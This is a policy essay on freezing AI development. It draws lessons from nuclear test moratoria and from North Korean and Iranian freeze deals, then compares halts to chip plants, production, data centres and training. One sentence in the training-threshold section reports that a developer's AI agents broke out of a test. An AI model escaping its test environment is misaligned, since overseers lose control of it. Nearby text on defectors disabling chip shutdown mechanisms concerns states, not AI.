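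Accumulation is more plausibly to blame here than in 1946. In the spring of 1969 outsiders could probably have verified a ban on MIRV tests, but by the end of 1970 that chance was gone, although neither government had become noticeably more hostile. Still, the tests initially continued because of a political choice rather than accumulation. Nixon and Kissinger wanted MIRVs, and nobody knows whether Moscow would have agreed to a moratorium, since its delegates never raised MIRVs in the first round of talks. Once completed, the tests limited what later negotiators could achieve. Kissinger spent much of 1973 and 1974 trying to get the Soviet Union to limit its MIRVs.

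The episode is also relevant to the argument that a lead gives a country bargaining power. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the American advantage in warheads would last as long as the agreement did. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Its missiles were also bigger, and Smith's agency had warned in 1969 that 400 of the largest could eventually carry 3,200 warheads. The United States led in MIRVs for about four years but did not obtain a limit on Soviet MIRVs in SALT I.

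In November 1974 the two leaders finally agreed on a limit, but it was high. Each side could have 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The SALT II treaty of 1979 solved the counting problem by type. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, and so did every launcher built for it. If a country had 100 such missiles and put single warheads on 60, all 100 still counted. The rule overstated some forces, but it removed any advantage in lying about whether a missile carried MIRVs. The Soviet Union even agreed to count silos at two bases as MIRVed because the single-warhead missiles there stood in launchers much like those of MIRVed ones. The US Senate never approved the treaty.

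A freeze on chips has the same weakness as the launcher freeze because developers can still improve their algorithms. Negotiators could borrow the SALT II rule by assuming that any data centre able to carry out a large training run is doing so. But militaries must flight-test missiles in the open before relying on them, while a company can train and test a model indoors, where a rival may see little more than the electricity use. The United States also needed years to refit its missiles with new warheads, whereas a company can put a better algorithm on all its chips within days.

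### Fissile material: new production and old stocks

Nuclear bombs need fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In March 1995 the Canadian diplomat Gerald Shannon got the Conference on Disarmament, a consensus-based forum in Geneva, to accept a mandate for negotiating a verifiable ban on making more of it for weapons. The members couldn't agree whether the ban should also cover existing stocks, so Shannon left that open and let any delegation raise it during the talks.

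More than thirty years later there is no treaty. A negotiating committee met for a few weeks in 1998. In May 2009 the conference adopted a work programme that included the talks, but Pakistan then blocked its implementation. Pakistan wants a treaty that deals with existing stocks, arguing that a ban on new production alone would preserve India's larger stock. India and most of the older nuclear powers want a treaty that covers only future production. Pakistan also objects to a 2008 decision by the main nuclear exporting countries to exempt India from their usual trade restrictions. India can now fuel some of its power stations with imported uranium and keep more of its own for bombs.

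The older powers could take that position because they had plenty of weapons material left over from the Cold War. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had all stopped making such material by 1996 or would soon stop. Their stocks have since shrunk. By 2013 Russia had diluted 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium into fuel for American power stations.

Pakistan instead expanded its production of weapons plutonium. It started its first reactor for this purpose in 1998 and had added three more by about 2015. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of scientists, estimated that Pakistan had roughly 0.1 tonnes of weapons plutonium in 2010, 0.2 tonnes in 2014 and 0.5 tonnes in the early 2020s. India's stock grew more slowly, from about 0.5 to 0.7 tonnes. The plutonium Pakistan has added since 2010 would be enough for about 80 bombs at 5 kilograms each.

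The growth of these stocks doesn't explain the deadlock very well. Countries were already arguing over existing material in 1995, before Pakistan had a significant plutonium stock. Pakistan accepted the mandate then and began to block talks only after the exporters had exempted India. Its objection also hasn't weakened as it caught up with India, as it should have if the size of the gap were the cause. Pakistan can reply that India also holds several tonnes of plutonium from power reactors that international inspectors don't monitor. Still, rivalry with India seems to explain both Pakistan's production and its refusal to negotiate. The delay mattered mostly because it gave Pakistan time to build a larger arsenal, which a treaty limited to new production would not reduce.

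Old stocks would be hard to verify even between friendly countries, because nobody can measure past production exactly. When the US Energy Department published its plutonium accounts for 1945 to 1994, its records showed 2.8 tonnes more than it could find in storage, enough for more than 500 bombs. Most of the gap probably came from poor measurements and material stuck in pipes or waste, but a foreign inspector could not have confirmed this. Chips are easier to account for because they are discrete objects and their makers keep sales records.

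A halt to chip production would put China roughly where Pakistan is, because it would have to stop adding chips while American companies held most of the world's AI compute. Plutonium from the 1960s still works in a bomb, but today's chips will soon be a small share of the world's total if growth continues. A country that is behind in chips can therefore hope to outgrow its rival's old stock, provided it can make or buy enough new ones. A production halt would prevent that, so Beijing would have good reason to demand, as Pakistan does, that any deal cover what the other side already owns.

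## Arms talks held under a freeze

In other negotiations, governments stopped something first and negotiated its future afterwards. Of the four nuclear freezes below, one led directly to the agreement its designers wanted, and three collapsed. In all three cases, the country that resumed the halted work had used the time for preparations the freeze didn't cover.

### Nuclear tests, 1958–61

By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were conducting dozens of nuclear tests a year, and the fallout was alarming the public. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests at the end of March. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to assess whether compliance with a test ban could be verified. According to the National Security Archive (2003), they concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of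 TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

President Dwight Eisenhower responded the next day with his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations* (1958), which offered to stop testing for one year from the start of talks unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. After an agreement, he would renew the halt a year at a time if the inspection system was working and wider arms talks were making progress.

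All three countries hurried to test before the talks opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union, which had ended its own testing halt in September, kept testing until 3 November. Eisenhower replied in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that this freed the United States from its offer to suspend tests, but it would not test for the time being. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 116 tests worldwide in 1958, more than twice as many as the year before, and none in 1959.

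Nobody built the monitoring posts, so each side had to rely on its own instruments, which could not easily tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The last American tests then seemed to show that the Geneva scientists had been too optimistic. The US State Department's Office of the Historian reports in its *Summary of Print Volume III* that the new data raised the estimated threshold for reliable underground detection from 5 kilotons to 20. Washington wanted to revise the inspection plans, but Moscow refused to reopen the question. The National Security Archive says the pessimistic data turned out to be wrong but had already damaged the talks.

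The terms also became looser. The United States and Britain extended their halt to the end of 1959, and the Soviet Union promised not to test until another country did, as TIME reported. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. From January 1960 the moratorium had no end date and no conditions. It lasted another 20 months, mainly because neither side wanted to be blamed for ending it. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

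The testing moratorium did not cover warhead production. The American stockpile tripled from 7,345 weapons in 1958 to 22,229 in 1961, according to Department of Energy figures. American military leaders had predicted that both countries would build more weapons to make up for slower technical progress. The moratorium probably wasn't the main cause, since the United States had already tested the designs it needed and was expanding production before the halt. Still, a pause in AI training that left chip factories running would similarly allow the supply of chips to keep growing.

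Even the word "test" was vague. In 1959 weapons designers at the American nuclear laboratory Los Alamos found that four types of weapon already in service might produce a nuclear explosion in an accident. Thorn and Westervelt, who worked there, describe the response in *Hydronuclear Experiments* (1987). The laboratory put a very small amount of plutonium or uranium into a weapon, set off the conventional explosives around it, and added a little more nuclear material each time until a reaction just began. Eisenhower approved the experiments on condition that they release no more nuclear energy than a pound of explosive, and his government ruled that they were not weapons tests. Los Alamos carried out 35 of them underground without announcing any. The largest released the energy of 0.4 pounds of explosive, far too little for the Soviet Union to detect. The ruling was reasonable, because the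 experiments couldn't help anyone design a new hydrogen bomb, but the Soviet Union had no say in it and couldn't check what the laboratory was doing.

In early 1960 the negotiators came close to a treaty that would ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend separately. They still had to agree on the length of that suspension and the number of inspections when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May. A summit in Paris that might have settled both issues then failed.

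On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It carried out more than 40 tests in about two months. The United States estimated the force of one at 58 megatons, roughly 4,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. President John F. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September. A Soviet delegate later explained that his country could not let the United States keep its lead in weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

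Kennedy said in a television address, printed in full in the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), that the Soviet Union had been preparing in secret for many months and that the United States knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He had looked into keeping American laboratories ready to test at short notice and found it impossible, because top scientists would not wait for an experiment that might never happen. Thorn and Westervelt likewise report that many of the testing experts at Los Alamos had moved to other work less than a year into the moratorium. Both accounts come from people who wanted to justify testing, but the problem is real for AI too. A company that stopped training new models would have trouble keeping its best researchers idle, while a government laboratory in a closed country might find it easier.

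The two superpowers carried out 244 nuclear tests from 1959 to 1962, an average of 61 a year, compared with 48 in 1957. The moratorium therefore postponed testing more than it reduced it.

The lasting agreement came in August 1963, two years after the collapse, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, the only kind for which the Americans insisted on inspectors inside the Soviet Union. The United States had suggested such a treaty as early as 1959, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected it until the spring of 1963. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 seems to have done more to change his mind than the three-year pause in testing. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but weapons development continued through underground tests.

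### North Korea's plutonium, 1994–2002

To get material for a bomb, a country can make plutonium in a reactor and chemically separate it from the used fuel (reprocessing), or enrich uranium in centrifuges. Reactors are hard to hide, but centrifuges fit in an ordinary-looking factory. In 1994 North Korea had a small working reactor at Yongbyon and was building two larger ones. It had just removed about 8,000 used fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for roughly five bombs, and inspectors already doubted the figures it had declared in 1992.

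The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. The text in the Peace Agreements Database gives North Korea one month to freeze its reactors and related plants, and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitor them throughout the freeze. North Korea also had to seal its reprocessing plant and store the fuel rods without extracting the plutonium, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. In return, it would receive 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year and two modern power reactors whose by-products are harder to use in bombs.

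The freeze came first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*, inspections to account for all of North Korea's nuclear material would come later, and the country would dismantle its reactors only after that. This sequence gave the United States a quick halt and let North Korea keep its bargaining chip.

The plutonium freeze worked for eight years. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon, with seals and cameras on the equipment, and found no sign that North Korea was making plutonium there. American officials had feared that the two larger reactors would eventually produce enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. North Korea left them unfinished for so long that they decayed, and it never completed them, even after the agreement ended.

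Meanwhile, North Korea obtained centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In the Agreed Framework, it had reaffirmed an earlier promise to South Korea not to build enrichment plants, but nobody, including the inspectors at Yongbyon, was checking whether it kept that promise. American diplomats confronted North Korea in October 2002 and said it had admitted to an enrichment programme, which it later denied. The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries in November. In December, North Korea removed the seals and expelled the inspectors. By mid-2003 it said it had reprocessed all 8,000 rods, and it tested a bomb in October 2006.

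Critics of the framework argue that it rewarded a government that was cheating all along. Its defenders reply that Washington gave up a working freeze on plutonium, the more urgent danger, to punish uranium enrichment. The timing supports the defenders, since North Korea could separate plutonium within months but didn't show outsiders a large centrifuge hall until 2010. The framework also had no standing body to handle suspected violations outside the frozen sites, which made it harder to punish the enrichment without losing the plutonium freeze.

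### Iran's enrichment, 2003–05

The isotope needed for a chain reaction makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising this share to between 3% and 5% for most power stations, or to about 90% for bombs. In October 2003, a year after its secret enrichment plant at Natanz was discovered, Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, as defined by the IAEA.

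The two sides soon disagreed about what "enrichment" included. Iran stopped feeding uranium into centrifuges but kept building them. It agreed to a broader halt in February 2004, then resumed part of the work that summer after the IAEA's governing board criticised Iran. According to MEMRI, an institute hostile to the Iranian government, Iran said its commitment was only temporary and that Europe had failed to keep its own promises.

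The negotiators closed most of these gaps in November 2004. The UK Parliament's *Paris Agreement* (2004) extends the suspension to making, importing, assembling and testing centrifuges, and to conversion, the process that turns uranium ore concentrate into gas for centrifuges. The IAEA would verify the suspension, which would last while the parties negotiated a long-term agreement. Europe offered trade talks and help with civilian nuclear power. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Temporarily Suspend Uranium-Enrichment Program* reports that Iran insisted the suspension was voluntary and not a legal obligation.

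Iran kept producing the gas until the suspension began on 22 November, according to an IAEA resolution (2004). Within days it asked to exempt 20 centrifuges. It eventually dropped the request. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Drops Key Demand, Agrees to Suspend Nuclear Enrichment* quotes an expert who thought the request was a tactic to gain advantage before the next round of talks.

The earlier, looser suspension had already given Iran time to remove a bottleneck. Hassan Rouhani, its chief negotiator, later told a closed meeting of Iranian officials that the country had finished its conversion plant at Isfahan while the Europeans were talking. He said Iran had agreed to stop only where it had no technical problems left to solve. He had reason to exaggerate, because hardliners were accusing him of giving too much away, but the plant did go from construction to production during the talks. Iran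 also kept building a reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium.

The Paris suspension lasted less than nine months. The Europeans wanted Iran to give up enrichment permanently, and Iran wanted to keep it. Since the temporary halt already gave the Europeans most of what they wanted, they had little reason to hurry. In August 2005 Iran rejected their proposal and restarted the Isfahan plant, and in early 2006 it resumed enrichment.

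Iran's buildup of centrifuges after 2005 is the best evidence in these cases that accumulation can make a later deal worse. In 2005 Iran had not yet run a full chain of 164 centrifuges. By late 2013 it had installed about 19,000, and the 2015 agreement let it enrich with 5,060. An earlier deal would probably also have allowed some centrifuges, because Iran proposed in March 2005 to start with about 3,000 and add more. But by 2013 the Europeans and Americans were negotiating over machines that already existed, and Iran had learned how to run them.

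### The Joint Plan of Action, 2013–16

By 2013 Iran was enriching some of its uranium to 20%, which takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach the 90% used in bombs. Sanctions had cut Iran's oil exports by more than half, and Rouhani had just become president. On 24 November, Iran signed an interim agreement, the Joint Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

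Unlike the Paris suspension, the 2013 interim deal let Iran continue enriching uranium, but only to 5%. Iran had to dilute half of its 20% uranium to 5% or less and turn the other half into an oxide for reactor fuel, which is harder to enrich further. It also had to convert newly produced 5% uranium to oxide, so that its stock of gas was no larger at the end of the period than at the beginning. It could replace broken centrifuges but not increase the number enriching, and it had to stop important work on the Arak reactor.

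The IAEA was already inspecting Iran's enrichment plants. The Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action* shows that the agreement gave IAEA inspectors daily access to camera records at Natanz and at Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. They could also visit the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges, and the uranium mines and mills. A secret enrichment plant would have needed centrifuges and uranium, so these visits made cheating harder even at sites the inspectors didn't know about.

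The deal with Iran had a first term of six months, renewable if both sides agreed, and a joint commission would oversee it, according to a European Union explainer on Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's weapons programmes. In return for the freeze, Iran got sanctions relief worth about $7 billion, including $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil money in instalments. The other governments could stop the payments if Iran broke the terms, and they kept their main sanctions on oil and banking.

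The plan took effect on 20 January 2014. By July Iran had diluted or converted all 209 kilograms of its 20% uranium gas. The parties missed their first deadline for a permanent agreement and extended the plan several times. Iran continued its research on better centrifuges, and in November 2014 it fed uranium into one model for the first time. The United States objected, Iran stopped, and the talks went on. Iran's stock of 5% gas also rose above the agreed level between deadlines, but Iran reduced it in time.

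The parties reached the long-term agreement in July 2015, and the interim limits stayed in force until it replaced them in January 2016. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) explicitly builds on the interim plan, and the joint commission and IAEA monitoring continued under it. American officials estimated that the agreement lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year.

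### What the more durable freezes had in common

| Freeze | Scope | Monitoring | Time limit | Ease of reversal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Nuclear explosions, but not warhead production or preparations for tests | Each side's own instruments; no inspectors | One year at first; none from 1960 | Months of preparation, which the other side could miss | Collapse, then a partial ban two years later |
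| North Korea, 1994–2002 | Plutonium production, but not enrichment in practice | IAEA inspectors, seals and cameras on site | None; later steps depended on building the new reactors | A few months to extract plutonium from the stored rods | Collapse after eight years; bomb test in 2006 |
| Iran, 2003–05 | Enrichment, and from late 2004 also centrifuge production and conversion | IAEA | As long as the talks lasted | Days to restart conversion | Collapse; no long-term deal for ten years |
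| Iran, 2014–16 | Enrichment above 5%, additional enriching centrifuges, key work at Arak | IAEA, with daily access | Six months, renewable | Quick to resume 20% enrichment, slow to rebuild the stock | Long-term agreement in 2015 |

The Agreed Framework's plutonium freeze and the Joint Plan worked better than the other two while they were in force. Inspectors knew which sites to watch, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the IAEA also verified the Paris suspension. Both of the more durable freezes also gave the country that stopped regular deliveries of oil or money. That country had something to lose every month, and the other side could respond to a violation by withholding deliveries instead of going straight to war or a new arms race. The Paris agreement mostly offered Iran the prospect of benefits after further talks.

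Both agreements also covered material that already existed. North Korea put its fuel rods into monitored storage, where they remained usable, and extracted the plutonium soon after the inspectors left. Iran diluted or converted its most dangerous uranium, so it would have needed many months to replace the stock if the deal had failed. Switching off AI chips and sealing the building would resemble North Korea's approach, since the owner could turn them back on. Dismantling some of the chips would be closer to Iran's approach.

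The Joint Plan also gave both sides a reason to finish the negotiations, because Iran was still under the main sanctions and the other governments still faced about 10,000 working centrifuges. A freeze on AI compute at present levels might lack this balance. The United States would keep its large lead and could be content to let talks drag on, much as the Europeans were in 2005, while China would have good reason to leave.

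Four cases are too few to establish a rule. Only one of these freezes, the 2013 interim deal with Iran, led directly to a long-term agreement, so anything unusual about it will look like a cause of success. Sanctions, a new Iranian president and secret American-Iranian talks earlier that year may have mattered more than the deal's design. Governments can also reach an agreement with no freeze in force, as they did with the test ban of 1963.

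Inspectors in Iran also had established methods, a great advantage that AI inspectors would lack. The IAEA had been accounting for nuclear material for decades, and its staff knew how to weigh a cylinder of uranium gas and measure its enrichment. Under the Joint Plan, they mainly had to visit more often and go to more places, so the plan could take effect eight weeks after it was signed. AI inspectors would be closer to the position of the scientists at Geneva in 1958, who had a plausible plan for 170 monitoring posts. Nobody had built that network, and within months new test data reopened the argument about what it could detect.

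## Choosing what to freeze

An AI model comes at the end of a long supply chain. One company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, a few plants use those machines, cloud companies install the finished chips in data centres, and developers train models on them. Governments could impose a halt at any of these steps. A halt near the start of the chain would be the easiest to monitor because few companies work there, but it might not affect developers for years. A halt to training would take effect at once, but chips would keep accumulating.

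| Target | What inspectors must watch | Delay before it limits developers | Who pays most | What continues to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New lithography machines and chip plants | One machine maker and the plants under construction | Years | Machine and chip makers | Chips, models, algorithms |
| Production of AI chips | A handful of plants | Several months | Chip makers and their shareholders | Installed chips for a while, then models and algorithms |
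| Chip sales and installation | Sellers, warehouses and data centres | Weeks to months | Chip makers and cloud companies | Unsold or uninstalled chips, models, algorithms |
| Data-centre construction | Large building sites | Probably a year or more | Builders and cloud companies | Chips in existing buildings and abroad |
| Training above a set size | Every cluster that could exceed the limit | None | AI developers | Chips, inference, smaller models |
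| All training | Any capable computer, or a few named companies | None | AI developers and researchers | Chips and inference |

### Lithography machines and chip plants

The machines that print the most advanced chips use extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength allows very fine circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to an essay in Mint by the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. Inspectors would have little trouble noticing a delivery that large.

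But the machines already in place will keep printing chips for many years. At Epoch AI's growth rates, the world's plants will be making very roughly 50 million H100-equivalents a year by the end of 2026, about as much as the entire stock then. If output stayed at that level, the stock would still almost double in the first year and grow by half in the second. Chip makers could also switch capacity from phone processors to AI chips. New plants take years to build, so a freeze that let owners finish those under construction would also allow output to rise.

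A halt to new machines would therefore do little for negotiators who expect to finish in two years. It matters more for keeping the supply chain easy to control afterwards. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the most detailed draft treaty, is stricter about machines than about chips. Members could normally sell each other chips, but sales of chip-making equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. A chip is useful for only a few years, while a country that acquired a chip industry and then left the treaty could supply itself for much longer.

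China might object to a halt on new chip plants because it would leave China dependent on Taiwan for leading chips. Fithian told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components.

### Production, sales and installation

A halt to chip production would also involve very few sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, notes that TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins its processors to memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. It concludes that governments could halt production in the worst case, and that nobody today could build a secret plant for leading AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only two or three plants could run the manufacturing process used for most AI chips in 2025. Barnett thinks new production is considerably easier to track than chips already sold. The main complication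 is China's chip industry, which is smaller but growing.

The delay comes from chips that are already being made or waiting to be installed. An advanced processor takes roughly three months to fabricate, and packaging, testing and server assembly take more time. On Epoch AI's figures, if all sales had stopped at the end of 2025, installing the chips that companies had already bought would still have increased the computing power in use by between a quarter and two-thirds. If only sales were stopped, makers could also keep producing chips and stockpile them. A freeze on installation would take effect sooner, but inspectors would have to watch every data centre, and the uninstalled chips would remain available.

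A production halt would be expensive. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it on AI infrastructure. On 14 September, the first trading day after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Investors were reacting to talk of slowing the development of new models, which would still leave chip makers with customers, whereas a halt to production would take away most of Nvidia's business.

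### Halts to data-centre construction

Some American legislators already support a kind of freeze. According to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium on AI data centres in June 2026. New York's pause on permits is a local version of this.

Such a halt would stop new buildings, but computing power could still grow. Owners could replace old chips with faster ones in the same halls, train whatever they liked on them, and put new capacity in another state or country. CNAS finds that electricity for data centres was the most common limit on AI growth in 2024 and 2025, but that the tightest limit was shifting to chip supply in 2026. A construction halt would have hurt developers quickly two years ago, but today they would probably fill their existing space first.

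A national moratorium would eventually slow American companies, since they can fit only so many chips into existing buildings. But it would not restrain China, and Chinese negotiators might see little need to offer anything for a halt that Congress had imposed for domestic reasons.

### Training runs above a threshold

A limit on training compute directly targets what people fear, which is a more capable model. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed an early version in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). States would regulate AI systems above 10^21 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. They would report where their large concentrations of hardware were, and negotiate over an enforcement agency after signing the treaty, so the ban would come before the full verification regime. They would also review the limits at least once a year, because better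 algorithms make it possible to train a more capable model with the same compute.

Miotti's draft went beyond a freeze by banning the possession and use of systems above the limit as well as their development. OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4, which was already a commercial product and, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its own later proposal, had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The draft also counted only calculations on 32-bit numbers, although developers were already training mostly with shorter ones.

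MIRI published that later proposal, by Scher and colleagues, in November 2025. It lets people keep using old models but restricts the training of new ones. Its compute count is either all operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The last column below is based on the paper's estimate of how fast 16 H100s can train in practice.

| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100s |
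|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, monitoring and approval | A week to two years |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited | More than ten weeks |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |

To get approval, a developer would have to hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data, and use only methods from an approved list. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector would both have to agree in writing, on site, before the run could start. The lower limit for existing models covers post-training, the additional training that adapts or improves a finished model. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many had open weights, so the limit is meant at least to prevent large improvements to them.

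Scher and colleagues call their draft treaty a halt, but it limits the compute for new models to far below the frontier. Grok 4 used about 500 times as much as the draft would allow. They chose a low limit because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because they expect algorithms to improve before any treaty takes effect.

The low limit makes enforcement much harder. At the speed the paper assumes, about 130 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in three months, and the chips sold by the end of 2025 would fill some 150,000 clusters of that size. This is why the MIRI draft would bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites. A run as large as Grok 4's would need about 65,000 H100s for the same three months, and a data centre that big is hard to hide. A government that wanted to freeze training quickly, with only intelligence agencies to check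 compliance, could more realistically start with a limit near today's largest runs. That limit would protect less against smaller runs with better algorithms.

The draft is also meant to slow progress in algorithms. It restricts research into more efficient general-purpose training, training spread across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Plants could keep producing chips only if inspectors could track their output. The United States and China could also agree on a yearly production limit that allowed for replacements and modest growth.

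A limit on training costs companies less than a production halt, at least at first. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that companies could keep serving customers with their current models, and one analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis expected no material slowdown in growth. OpenAI paused training of new models after its agents broke out of a test and has since resumed, which shows how quickly a developer can stop and restart.

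Current models may be part of the danger. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats the abilities to restrict training, post-training and inference as separate. If someone has already trained a dangerous model, limits on training matter less, and authorities need to control how people run it, including for automated AI research.

### All compute on inference

A ban on all training would be unenforceable, because one person with one computer can train a small model. Governments could instead ban training at a few companies, which the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests as a first step for the United States. The leading developers could use their compute only to run models for outside customers, and would have to leave the rest idle. This would stop their internal experiments as well as their large training runs.

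Auditors with the same access as employees would check that the customers' work was real. They would also need to stop developers from buying training data that a friendly company had generated for them with their own models, and from saving customers' conversations to train on later. The proposal would require developers to agree not to do either. It concedes that they might still generate training data in advance, and that engineers would keep making inference more efficient.

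The AI Futures Project believes that the government could impose such a pause with almost no preparation, and intends it as a stopgap. One later rule would let companies resume some training but require them to reserve, for example, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that they would have to publish. Another would allow training but forbid using any model less than nine months old for AI research. Eventually, outside assessors might limit the risk each company could create.

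The stopgap looks like the fastest option for a government acting alone. But companies can earn money from every additional chip, which encourages them to buy more, and those chips could be used for training when the rule ended.

### Hardware overhang

The return of those chips would create a hardware overhang. Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents, the stock doubles every year, and the largest training run always uses 1% of the stock for four months. At the start, that run uses 100,000 H100-equivalents. Governments then halt training for three years but let chip production continue.

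The stock reaches 20 million after one year, 40 million after two, and 80 million after three. The new chips are busy serving customers, but their owners can switch many of them to training. A developer can therefore start a run on 800,000 H100-equivalents the day the halt ends, eight times as many as in the last run before it. Without a halt, developers would have reached that size in three doublings, with a chance to study each generation of models before training the next.

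If governments had halted chip production instead, the stock would have stayed at 10 million and the largest run at 100,000. Growth would resume from those levels. The last column of the table adds the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms that Scher and colleagues take from past trends.

| Policy for three years | Largest run at the end, in H100-equivalents | Growth from hardware | Growth from hardware and algorithms |
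|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 800,000 | 2-fold each year | 6-fold each year |
| Training halt only | 800,000 | 8-fold at once | 216-fold at once |
| Production halt only | 100,000 | None | 3-fold each year |
| Both | 100,000 | None | 27-fold at once |

The 216-fold and 27-fold jumps are probably too high, because researchers need training experiments to find better algorithms and a halt would slow them down. But a production halt removes only the part of the overhang that comes from chips. It also doesn't stop a developer from using more of the existing chips for one run. In the example, moving from 1% to 10% of the stock would allow a tenfold jump. And if companies kept building plants during the halt, production would restart at a higher rate than before.

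An overhang is also dangerous if a deal breaks down early. Plan A would let data centres multiply under joint monitoring, and critics worry about what a country could do with them if it suddenly walked out. Plan A's answer, as Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's data centres. It is hard to build such a threat into a deal meant to reduce the risk of war. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a delay of days in destroying the defector's compute could be fatal. The defector might also have secretly disabled the chips' shutdown mechanisms, or copied its model weights elsewhere before an attack. A smaller stock of compute at the start would make the problem easier to manage.

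### The hardwired pause

The "hardwired pause" is meant to let inference grow without creating an overhang. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities, including Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, proposed it in October 2026. It would stop the training of new frontier models for about ten years.

The proposal has three stages. First, governments would register nearly all existing chips that can train large models and check that their owners weren't using them to do so. Second, plants would stop making such chips and switch to inference-only chips, which run finished models quickly but are impractical for training. Third, once enough of the new chips were available, the old ones would be phased out. Training capacity would then shrink while inference capacity grew, so a country that broke the agreement late in the pause would have fewer chips for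 training than one that broke it early.

Holliday says the new chips would restrict operations that training needs, and that makers could set them to run only approved models. Since training and inference share much of their arithmetic, engineers would have to show that determined users couldn't work around the restriction. The safest version has one model's weights permanently etched into the chip.

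AI Central's *Hardwired* describes one such chip, the HC1, on which the Toronto company Taalas has fixed a small open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Taalas reports that the HC1 produces text for each user 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200. The chip needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would take about 125 chips, so the HC1 does not yet show that the idea works for the largest models. The chip also has a little rewritable memory for small adjustments to the model, and regulators would have to decide whether to allow them.

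These differences affect where inspectors should look. If inspectors closed the memory and packaging lines, manufacturers could still make chips like the HC1. But they might also be able to make the wafer-sized processors of the American company Cerebras, which keep their memory on the chip and can train models.

Model-specific chips have sold poorly because developers replace their best models so often. The Mint essay predicts that a pause would solve this, since a chip built for one model would stay useful for years. That is plausible only if buyers believe the pause will last. Designing and mass-producing the new chips would also take time, and until they were ready, everyone would have to use the old ones.

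The authors also acknowledge that a poor census of old chips could ruin the plan, and that the companies whose models won approval might become monopolies. They think large-scale cheating would be difficult. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips four to six months to train, and a cheater would have to pretend all that time that the chips were doing something else. Scientists could still train models openly at internationally governed sites. But the pause does not stop people from using a growing number of AI agents to look for better algorithms, which would be ready when training resumed.

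### Dismantling the supply chain

The most drastic proposal is to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. The AI researcher David Krueger argues for this in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*. He thinks it could spare the world a choice between governments that spy on everything people do with computers and terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.

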